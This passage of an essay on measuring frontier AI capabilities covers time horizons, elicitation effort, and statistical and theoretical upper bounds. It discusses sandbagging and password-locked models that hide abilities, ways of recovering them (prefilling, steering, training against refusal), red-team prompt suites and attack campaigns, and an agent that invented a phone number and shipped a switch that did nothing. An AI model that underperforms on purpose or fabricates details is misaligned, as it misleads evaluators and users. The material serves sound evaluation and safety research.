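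The differences between fields are larger still. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's median horizon across many kinds of task is 12 hours, that the horizons follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that one standard deviation is a factor of five. One kind of task in a hundred would then have a horizon above about 500 hours, and one in a hundred would have a horizon below 17 minutes. A safety case that depends on the model being unable to do any of a hundred dangerous things has to account for the longest horizons, and the average is a poor guide to those.

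Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little correlation between human time and success on video understanding, and that another group found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR did find similar exponential trends in several fields, but a critic replied in Transformer, an AI news publication, that those measurements are less independent than they look. The critic says many of them rely on guessed human times and similarly unrealistic tasks, and believes the leading companies are training hard for all of them. If so, agreement between the trends adds little to the evidence from each one.

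### Benchmark scores and real work

Scores can understate what a model can do, but there is also good evidence that they overstate how useful it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on ECI. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings.

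This is the work of one organisation, whose staff both wrote the standard and did the grading. But a single ability scale can't easily explain the 17-point difference between two models with the same index score. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a reason not to let AI systems do the grading.

Naam found a larger gap in the same direction, with horizons converted from ECI scores 33 to 41 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. He attributes the gap partly to selection, because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark and leave out the messiness of ordinary work. He also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

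In an addendum, Naam lists and answers three objections from critics. One is that ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. This could matter a good deal, because his figure of 26.7 hours for September's best models lies beyond the range in which METR trusts even its direct measurements. But the objection probably doesn't remove the gap, because METR directly measured Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, still more than 15 times the roughly 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies for OpenAI's internal work.

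One objection is that Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview, may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam could not test this properly because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Epoch's results suggest that Claude models do have an advantage in real work, but that it is too small to close the gap, since even Fable 5.2 fell short on every task.

The objection about impossible tasks may be the most serious. METR checks its tasks, and people have completed many of them, but an employee may ask a model for something that nobody could do with the information provided. If 20% of requests are like that, no model can reach 80% success at any length, and its 80% horizon is zero. If 15% are impossible, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of about 10. With 18%, it shrinks by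 a factor of about 46, which would more than account for the gap. Comparing 50% horizons would be a good test of this objection, because they would fall only by about half in both cases.

The human hours may not be equivalent either. METR's task lengths reflect people who are new to a project, as a freelancer would be, and METR warns that an expert who knows the context would be faster. If OpenAI's staff need a quarter of the time a newcomer does, that alone would make the two scales differ fourfold.

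These objections could explain much of Naam's ratio, but they do little to show that benchmark horizons measure everyday usefulness. A manager who wants to hand over a morning's work also cares about the impossible requests and missing context, and has to spend time finding out which results are wrong. Naam's figures and Epoch's grades are better evidence of usefulness to that manager than METR's curve.

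Time horizons still don't set an upper limit on what the models can do. If OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is 12 minutes and the slope is again 0.6, the 50% horizon is about two hours, and the model would still complete 14% of tasks that take a person 40 hours. With the same 80% horizon and a slope of 1, it would complete 2%. Either rate would make the model too unreliable for week-long projects, but an attacker who can choose among many targets and can tell when an attack has worked may need only one success.

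## Experiments that vary how hard testers try

Experimenters can measure part of a model's elicitation gap by testing the model with little effort and then with a lot. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because that would require knowing the best performance the model could have shown.

### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on one benchmark may be a bigger improvement than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

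1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with computing power C, and record its score p.
2. Add an enhancement, such as a better prompt or a web browser, and record the new score p*.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, suppose a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 50%. If reaching 50% without that prompt would take five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

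Davidson and colleagues compared published results rather than running their own experiments, so they could often estimate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's results on these tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have. It used about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training.

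Most of the enhancements studied had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks with no extra training, although each answer took about ten times the computing power. The largest gains were limited to narrow skills. InstructGPT, OpenAI's method for training models to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests.

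One of these cases was the Minerva model, whose MATH score surprised forecasters in 2022. Its developers fine-tuned it on carefully cleaned scientific text, had it answer each question many times, and submitted the most common answer. Together these steps gained more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed most of that improvement.

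Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and they could not tell how much several enhancements would help when combined. But the estimates show that cheap changes after training can improve a model as much as a much larger training run would.

### Larger budgets and more attempts

More recent studies vary testers' effort under controlled conditions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models the same simple scaffold and between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the software had saved it. Each model made five attempts at every task under each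 condition.

The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token limit to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Study's limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
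| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits on those benchmarks were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on them by about 25%.

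Hacking tasks benefit from even larger budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that AISI and Irregular had each run on their own private tasks. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the last. An attempt at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average.

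A low token limit also shortens the measured time horizon. Tasks that take people longer require more tokens, so agents run out on the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from about two hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the higher limit. AISI had earlier measured a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit. If the same correction applied to that figure, the true doubling time would be about three months.

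More tokens don't always help. When METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 32 million tokens instead of 8 million on software tasks, its time horizon barely changed. The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 general tasks at low and high reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3% to 55.9%, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 25.5 percentage points to 4.3.

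### Better scaffolds

Results on scaffolds are just as mixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a preregistered test of five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another had it write a complete plan before acting, and the most elaborate divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

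On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. This excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold did worst, but it also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. Some of that could be chance, because the best and worst of three noisy scores would usually differ even if the scaffolds were equally good.

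Among Anthropic's models, Opus, the strongest, gained the most from scaffolding on the harder questions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Starace also cites the forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with more on a test of fixing software bugs.

METR found no such benefit. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. METR suggests that this is unsurprising because people mostly use those products interactively, while its tests give the model no human to consult.

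Budget size may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points across scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A wasteful scaffold can do nearly as well as an efficient one if the budget is large, but much worse if it is small. A test that varies only the scaffold or only the budget can miss this.

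### AISI's protocol and the question of when to stop

Testers can always try one more prompt, so they need a procedure and a rule for stopping. In July 2025, AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which summarises the checklist its own teams use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds suggested sizes for each set of tasks and refers readers to AISI for details. Combined, the two documents give roughly this sequence:

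1. Establish a baseline score to compare later results with, decide how to analyse the results, and run a small pilot.
2. Divide the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks to explore by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end.
3. Improve the prompts, tools and scaffold on the tuning tasks. Fix gross failures, work through the known prompting techniques, and record every change, including those that didn't help.
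4. Stop, run the final set-up on the held-out tasks, and report that score.

The held-out tasks guard against exaggeration. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 40%. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 53% on average, just by luck. On new tasks it will score about 40%, so a tester who reports the 53% has overstated the lower bound.

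Deciding when to stop is harder. METR (2024) proposed a rule based on why the model fails. Some failures are spurious, such as a refusal, a badly formatted answer or a bug in the scaffold, and a small fix removes them. Others seem real, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. Testers may stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure. They may also stop if new types keep appearing after they have dealt with the five most important causes.

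The testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR described these guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. The rule also depends on what the testers know, because a failure counts as real if nobody sees an obvious fix.

For token budgets, AISI now checks whether raising the limit still lets a model solve harder tasks. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, 100 attempts at $2 each produce one success, so the cost per success is $200. Spending $10 on each attempt produces 20 successes at $50 per success, and spending $50 on each produces 25 at $200 per success. The $10 limit has the lowest cost per success, and a tester with little money might sensibly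 stop there. But an attacker who badly wants one of the five extra successes would pay for the $50 attempts.

### Models with a hidden ability

Testers who follow all these steps still don't know how much they have missed. Researchers can find out how well elicitation works by hiding an ability in a model themselves, so they know what it can do. They usually do this with a password lock, which means training the model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password.

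*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring out a model's hidden ability, even if the demonstrations came from a narrower field than the ability. When the researchers could judge answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, compared more techniques and made the ability harder to recover in some of its password-locked models by applying a method called circuit-breaking. Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's answers, while circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to differ when the password is missing, so a clever prompt has less of the normal process to restore.

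The researchers hid two kinds of ability, answering multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and writing programs. They then tried three main approaches:

- Prompting included showing the model solved examples and prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer.
- Activation steering changed the model's internal activity while it was answering.
- Fine-tuning changed the model itself through further training.

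On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model. It was somewhat harder to recover in the circuit-broken models, but combining techniques worked quite well. Steering failed on both kinds. On the programming tasks, only further training recovered the circuit-broken models' ability, after every prompting and steering technique had failed. Ordinary fine-tuning worked, and so did training the model not to refuse. The researchers recommend training against refusal when good demonstrations are unavailable.

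The difference between the tasks makes sense because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a prompt has to steer the model only briefly, whereas a program has to be right from beginning to end. Fine-tuning probably did best because it can alter the lock, while a prompt has to work around it. Fine-tuning also has little to add, since the model can already program and only has to learn to behave as if the password were there.

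Outside the laboratory, success after fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because the training might have taught the model something it could not do before. To check, a tester can give the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the ability. If only the first model improves quickly, it probably already had the ability.

Real testers also have less to work with than these researchers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that anyone who knew the password would not need elicitation. Prefilling an answer recovers part of the locked model's ability without a password, demonstrations or training. The paper's method therefore compares the model's internal activity with and without a prefilled answer, and uses the difference to look for the components involved in hiding the ability.

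Success on locked models may not carry over to ordinary ones. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that its models differ from natural cases in which elicitation fails. A locked model has a complete skill behind a recently added password, and the researchers know which skill to look for. An ordinary model may have most of the parts of a skill but need a tool, a long plan or an unusual way of dividing the work to combine them. There may also be no demonstrations if no person has done the task. Failure on a locked model therefore shows that a technique can miss an ability, but success is limited evidence because the test is fairly easy. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and this possibility weakens any negative result.

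### A few long trials with human help

Benchmarks need many tasks, which keeps the budget for each one small. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that this works for measuring average performance but not for finding the most a system can do, which a single success can show. They recommend giving an agent one long task in a realistic setting, spending freely, and reading its records closely. They also recommend that people step in when something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent, because a benchmark would count that as a failure of ability.

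In their own trial, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it had already received.

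The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Without being asked, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. Setting up the trial also took eight hours of human work and two rehearsals. Larger trials cost much more. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler.

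The records also showed problems that a pass/fail score would have missed. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

An agent's success under favourable conditions gives a lower bound on what agents can achieve, though Kapoor and colleagues describe such trials as a way to find the upper bound. This lower bound is often much higher than the one a benchmark gives, which makes it useful as an early warning.

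A failure in such a trial is weak evidence that the agent lacks the ability. If an agent would succeed one time in ten, three attempts will all fail 73% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the trials are hard to repeat and cannot rank models, and that help from people can make it unclear what the agent achieved by itself. Judging the results also takes experts a lot of time, and they may still miss something in records that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

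### When a score stops rising

If a model's score stops rising despite more effort, the final score may be its limit. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat if, at the rate of gain over the last doubling of tokens, ten times as many tokens would add less than one point. By this standard, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench. But all six were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token limit, as were all ten models on AISI's set of short hacking tasks, so those scores are only lower bounds.

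Even the flat curves apply to only one way of using tokens. On HealthBench, making a single attempt longer hardly helped, but splitting the same total number of tokens between ten shorter attempts did. If success means beating the median score, one long attempt succeeded on 50% of the tasks, while at least one of the ten shorter attempts succeeded on 78%. This comparison uses the marking scheme to pick the best answer, which a real user might not be able to do.

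*Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows the same problem on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. When the model wrote several independent solutions and the best one counted, it solved 80% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000. A tester using only this method might have concluded that the model's limit was about 80%. But when the model could get feedback on its solution and revise it, its success rate rose from 58% with 1,000 tokens to 93% with 5,000 and at least 97.8% with 20,000.

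A curve can also flatten because the model gives up. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, two models attempted hacking tasks. One typically used all its tokens when it failed, but its success rate rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens. The other gave up long before the limit. A larger budget doesn't help a model that gives up early, so its curve would be flat even if continuing would have solved the task.

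A flat curve estimates the maximum over token budgets for one method, not over every method in the earlier formula's C. A method not yet invented could still raise the score, as written-out reasoning later did for GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by adding protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Past gains can help set the buffer's size, but the next gain could be larger.

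A tester can still make a good case for a narrower claim, a conditional upper bound. For example, she might say that over the next six months, users who cannot fine-tune the model and have at most 50 million tokens per attempt will not get it to succeed at a certain kind of attack more than 5% of the time. Flat curves with several scaffolds would support this claim, as would low scores after fine-tuning and failed attempts by other teams to do better.

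How much evidence those failed attempts add depends on how likely each team was to find a better method. Suppose a much better method exists and each team has an independent 30% chance of finding it. Three teams would all miss it 34% of the time, but ten would all miss it only 3% of the time, so ten failures would make the bound quite plausible. If the method depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, each team's chance is close to zero and ten failures add almost nothing. More effort can raise the lower bound and make a conditional upper bound plausible, but it cannot prove one. A theorem on what evaluators can certify addresses how much of this uncertainty testing could ever remove.

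## What statistics and mathematical proof can rule out

If a model fails every attempt at a task, statistics can set an upper bound only on its success rate. The bound gets lower as the number of failed attempts grows. Three failures are weak evidence, while 30,000 show that success is rare under the conditions tested.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model succeeds on one attempt, and assume that attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n failures, testers usually set this chance to 5%:

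(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures the bound is about 1%, and after 30,000 it is about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If p were higher than the bound, an unbroken run of failures this long would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound, since that chance also depends on how likely a high rate was beforehand.

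Even a very low success rate can matter if many people use a model. At one success in 10,000, a million attempts would produce about 100 successes, and an attacker who tried 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks and the elicitation used in the test. It limits the success rate s(M, B) under one set of conditions B, not the maximum success rate across all conditions. For example, models solved some of the AISI hacking tasks only with a larger token budget. On those tasks, 30,000 failures with the smaller budget would have given a correct bound for that budget, but the bound would not have applied to the larger one.

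An average score can also fail to reveal a task that the model always solves. If the model can reliably solve 0.5% of a large pool of tasks, a tester who draws 300 tasks at random from the pool has a 22% chance of drawing none of the ones it can solve.

### Which rates existing test suites can exclude

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight public test suites. Most are collections of red-team prompts, which try to get harmful output from a model. AdvBench, a widely cited suite, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. The table shows how often a model with a given rate of harmful output would still produce a clean result.

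| True rate of harmful output | Clean result on 520 prompts | Clean result on 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 299,572 |

If a model has no failures on AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. These suites can therefore rule out common failures but are far too small to rule out rare ones.

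Kaur also measures the evidence in bits, as in the earlier calculation of surprise. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. Finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts gives 3.8 bits in favour of the lower rate, which multiplies its odds by almost 14. If the rate is either one in 10,000 or one in 20,000, the same result gives only 0.04 bits, while one harmful answer among the 520 would give almost one bit in favour of the higher rate.

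How much evidence a company needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates are equally likely before testing, a higher rate of 1% means the company would need a clean result on 915 prompts to choose the lower rate. With a higher rate of one in 10,000, it would need about 92,000 prompts.

All these numbers depend on the prompts being independent, but suites often contain many variations on a few templates. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on AdvBench would then be close to 2% instead of 0.57%, although Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

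The prompts may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared the prompts in two suites to about 9,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This comparison covers ordinary use, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so we don't know how closely the suites resemble those. Without some reason to think that results on the two kinds of prompt would be similar, a clean result on the test prompts puts no limit on the rate for real ones.

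A bound on harmful output is not a bound on ability either, because a model may be able to write dangerous instructions but refuse. A skilled and persistent attacker may get past the refusals, so a failed attack can be much more informative than a failed prompt. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, that is 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. It would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful output to get equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful output is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

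The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. The testers also need the 90% figure, which they can estimate by running the campaign against a model known to have the ability. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur writes that they almost never report how often the campaigns succeed against them.

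### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Counting only successes and failures discards information, because a prompt that failed once might work one time in three or one time in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces a given behaviour, either by running the prompt many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to the highest one in a much larger set.

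The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k),

where A and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 works with a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 works with a probability of at least one in 10,000. The value of −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. If each further tenfold increase in n lowers it by another third, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about 0.2% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. Someone who tried the first 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen only failures.

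Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of the ten with the highest probabilities, was too low 72% of the time.

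These results are good, and a developer could use them to find a problem before millions of customers do. But they are still forecasts, and a tenfold error could turn 1.7% into 17%. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times as large as the small ones, while a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also drew both sets from the same source and simulated attackers who did not learn from earlier failures, so the curve can't account for a new style of attack or a better scaffold.

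### What an evaluator can certify

Testers can count only the successes they recognise. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks how much evaluators can establish about a model if there are differences they cannot see.

The theory describes each evaluator and each model by a partition, a division of all possible inputs into groups. Two inputs are in the same group if the evaluator or model cannot tell them apart. A model's partition is at least as fine as an evaluator's if the model can distinguish every pair of inputs that the evaluator can.

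Mahran illustrates this with twenty worked solutions to a problem, but four are enough. Suppose a solution's final answer is 3 or 8 and its reasoning is valid (V) or flawed (F), so the inputs are V3, F3, V8 and F8. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them only into two groups, {V3, F3} and {V8, F8}.

In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends the model an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge. The table shows the replies of three models. Model A reads both the reasoning and the answer, model B only the answer, and model C only the reasoning.

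| Input | Replies the judge accepts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | V3, F3 | V3 | V3 | V3 |
| F3 | V3, F3 | V3 | V3 | F3 |
| V8 | V8, F8 | V8 | V8 | V3 |
| F8 | V8, F8 | V8 | V8 | F3 |

The theorem Mahran calls "emulation from above" applies to model A. If a model's partition is at least as fine as the judge's and every input has an acceptable reply, some rule for replying passes every test the judge can grade. Model A has all the information the judge has, so it can identify which of the judge's groups an input belongs to and reply with any member of that group. In the table, its replies are identical to model B's, so the judge cannot tell that A reads the reasoning and B does not.

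The "detection from below" theorem covers model C. If a model cannot distinguish two inputs and no reply is acceptable for both, it must fail on at least one of them. Model C doesn't read the final answer, so it gives V3 and V8 the same reply, which cannot end in both 3 and 8.

Passing the echo test on every input therefore shows that a model's partition is at least as fine as the judge's, but it sets no upper limit on how fine the partition is. We can infer from a failure that the model confuses some pair of inputs only if the model is cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever it can. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone must assume this cooperation to argue that a model lacks an ability.

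Larger budgets and better prompts don't remove this limit, because they don't change what a grader can recognise. In the example, a judge who also reads the reasoning would accept only V3 as a reply to V3. Model A could then show that it reads the reasoning, and model B would fail. The same problem could arise with research plans, because a grader who can't tell a good plan from an excellent one can't certify that a model writes excellent ones.

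### How far the partition theory reaches

Real tests don't meet several of the theory's assumptions. To be sure of finding a confused pair, the judge has to try every input. That takes four trials in the example, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token prompts.

The basic theory also assumes that the same input always gets the same reply. If model C chose its replies at random, it would have at most a 25% chance of passing on both V3 and V8. Testing both inputs five times would reduce that chance to less than 0.1%. A harder problem is that real models don't divide inputs into sharp groups. They may distinguish two inputs only slightly, or only some of the time, and Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to such cases.

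"Emulation from above" also shows only that a suitable rule for replying exists. The model might be unable to carry it out, and the theory doesn't account for that difficulty.

The theory's biggest limitation is that it concerns discrimination, the ability to tell inputs apart, rather than competence. A photocopier passes every echo test because it returns whatever page it receives, but it cannot do arithmetic. Likewise, a language model that can repeat its prompt has the finest possible partition of its inputs. As Mahran acknowledges, its wrong answers are then failures of competence, and "detection from below" can detect almost nothing.

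The negative result is therefore the most useful part for language models. Mahran's argument implies that even a model's replies to every possible input would not reveal which distinctions it draws but does not use. Whether these distinctions count as an ability depends on the definition. If an ability is only what a prompt can elicit, the replies to all prompts would show everything the model can do, at least to a grader who can recognise every success. If the definition also covers what a model can do after further training, the unused distinctions might count, because training might bring them into use.

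Tools that read a model's internal activity have a similar limit. If a tool gives the same reading for two inputs, the model may still distinguish them in a way the tool doesn't detect.

### Limits on a single pass

A model's design can limit what it computes, so an upper bound can come from design as well as behaviour. Almost all large language models are transformers, which send text through a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred. Each layer updates every token at the same time, using information from the others. One pass through all the layers produces one new token. A longer text takes more work in each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps in each pass stays the same.

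In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a certain kind of circuit can do anything a transformer can do in one pass. Each gate in the circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on, and the circuit's depth doesn't grow with the length of the text. Computer scientists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. The proof allows the numbers inside the transformer to become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the same limit holds at levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

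Suppose a text lists thousands of swaps between five cups in a row. The obvious way to find the final order is to make the swaps one at a time. A circuit can save some depth by combining swaps in parallel, but most researchers believe that no fixed-depth circuits in TC⁰ can find the final order for lists of every length. If they are right, every transformer that has to answer immediately will get some lists wrong, however well it is trained. The same applies to deciding whether one place can be reached from another along one-way streets, and to solving systems of linear equations.

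Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve short instances of the same problems. The limit also concerns only exact solutions, so a model that is rarely wrong could still be very useful.

More importantly, we can prove that one pass stays within TC⁰, but no one has proved that the cups problem lies outside it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is still open whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If they were equal, the limit would not exclude any of the three problems above.

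Some limits can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Real models store each number with a fixed number of bits, and Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that no such transformer can decide in one pass, for sequences of every length, whether more than half of the digits are ones. This bound is sound, but it concerns a task that a person could do by counting on paper, given enough time.

### What written steps and tools change

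The limit is higher when a model can write intermediate steps before it answers, as reasoning models do. Each token it writes adds another pass, and later passes can read that token, so the text serves as working memory. In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after each swap. Each pass then does only a little of the work, and a longer list of swaps only requires more writing.

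Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of steps. The table combines their results with one from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, with n as the length of the input. Some results assume small changes to the standard design.

| Steps the model may write | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
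| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with very little working memory |
| About n | The cups problem and others like it, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem for which log n steps would help, so a few extra words may add little. If the usual conjectures hold, a number of steps proportional to n makes a clear difference. Experiments are consistent with this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic tasks. On the three that need many dependent steps, the transformers succeeded only when they wrote out the steps.

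These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and training may never find those weights. A model with no limit on how much it writes can therefore still fail at simple tasks. The upper limits are more dependable because they hold for any weights.

Tools weaken the limits further. A model that can run programs could copy the list of swaps into a short script and let an ordinary computer find the order. The single-pass theorem still applies to the model, but not to the model and the computer together. Most agents now work this way, often for millions of tokens, so a proof about one pass rules out little of what they can do.

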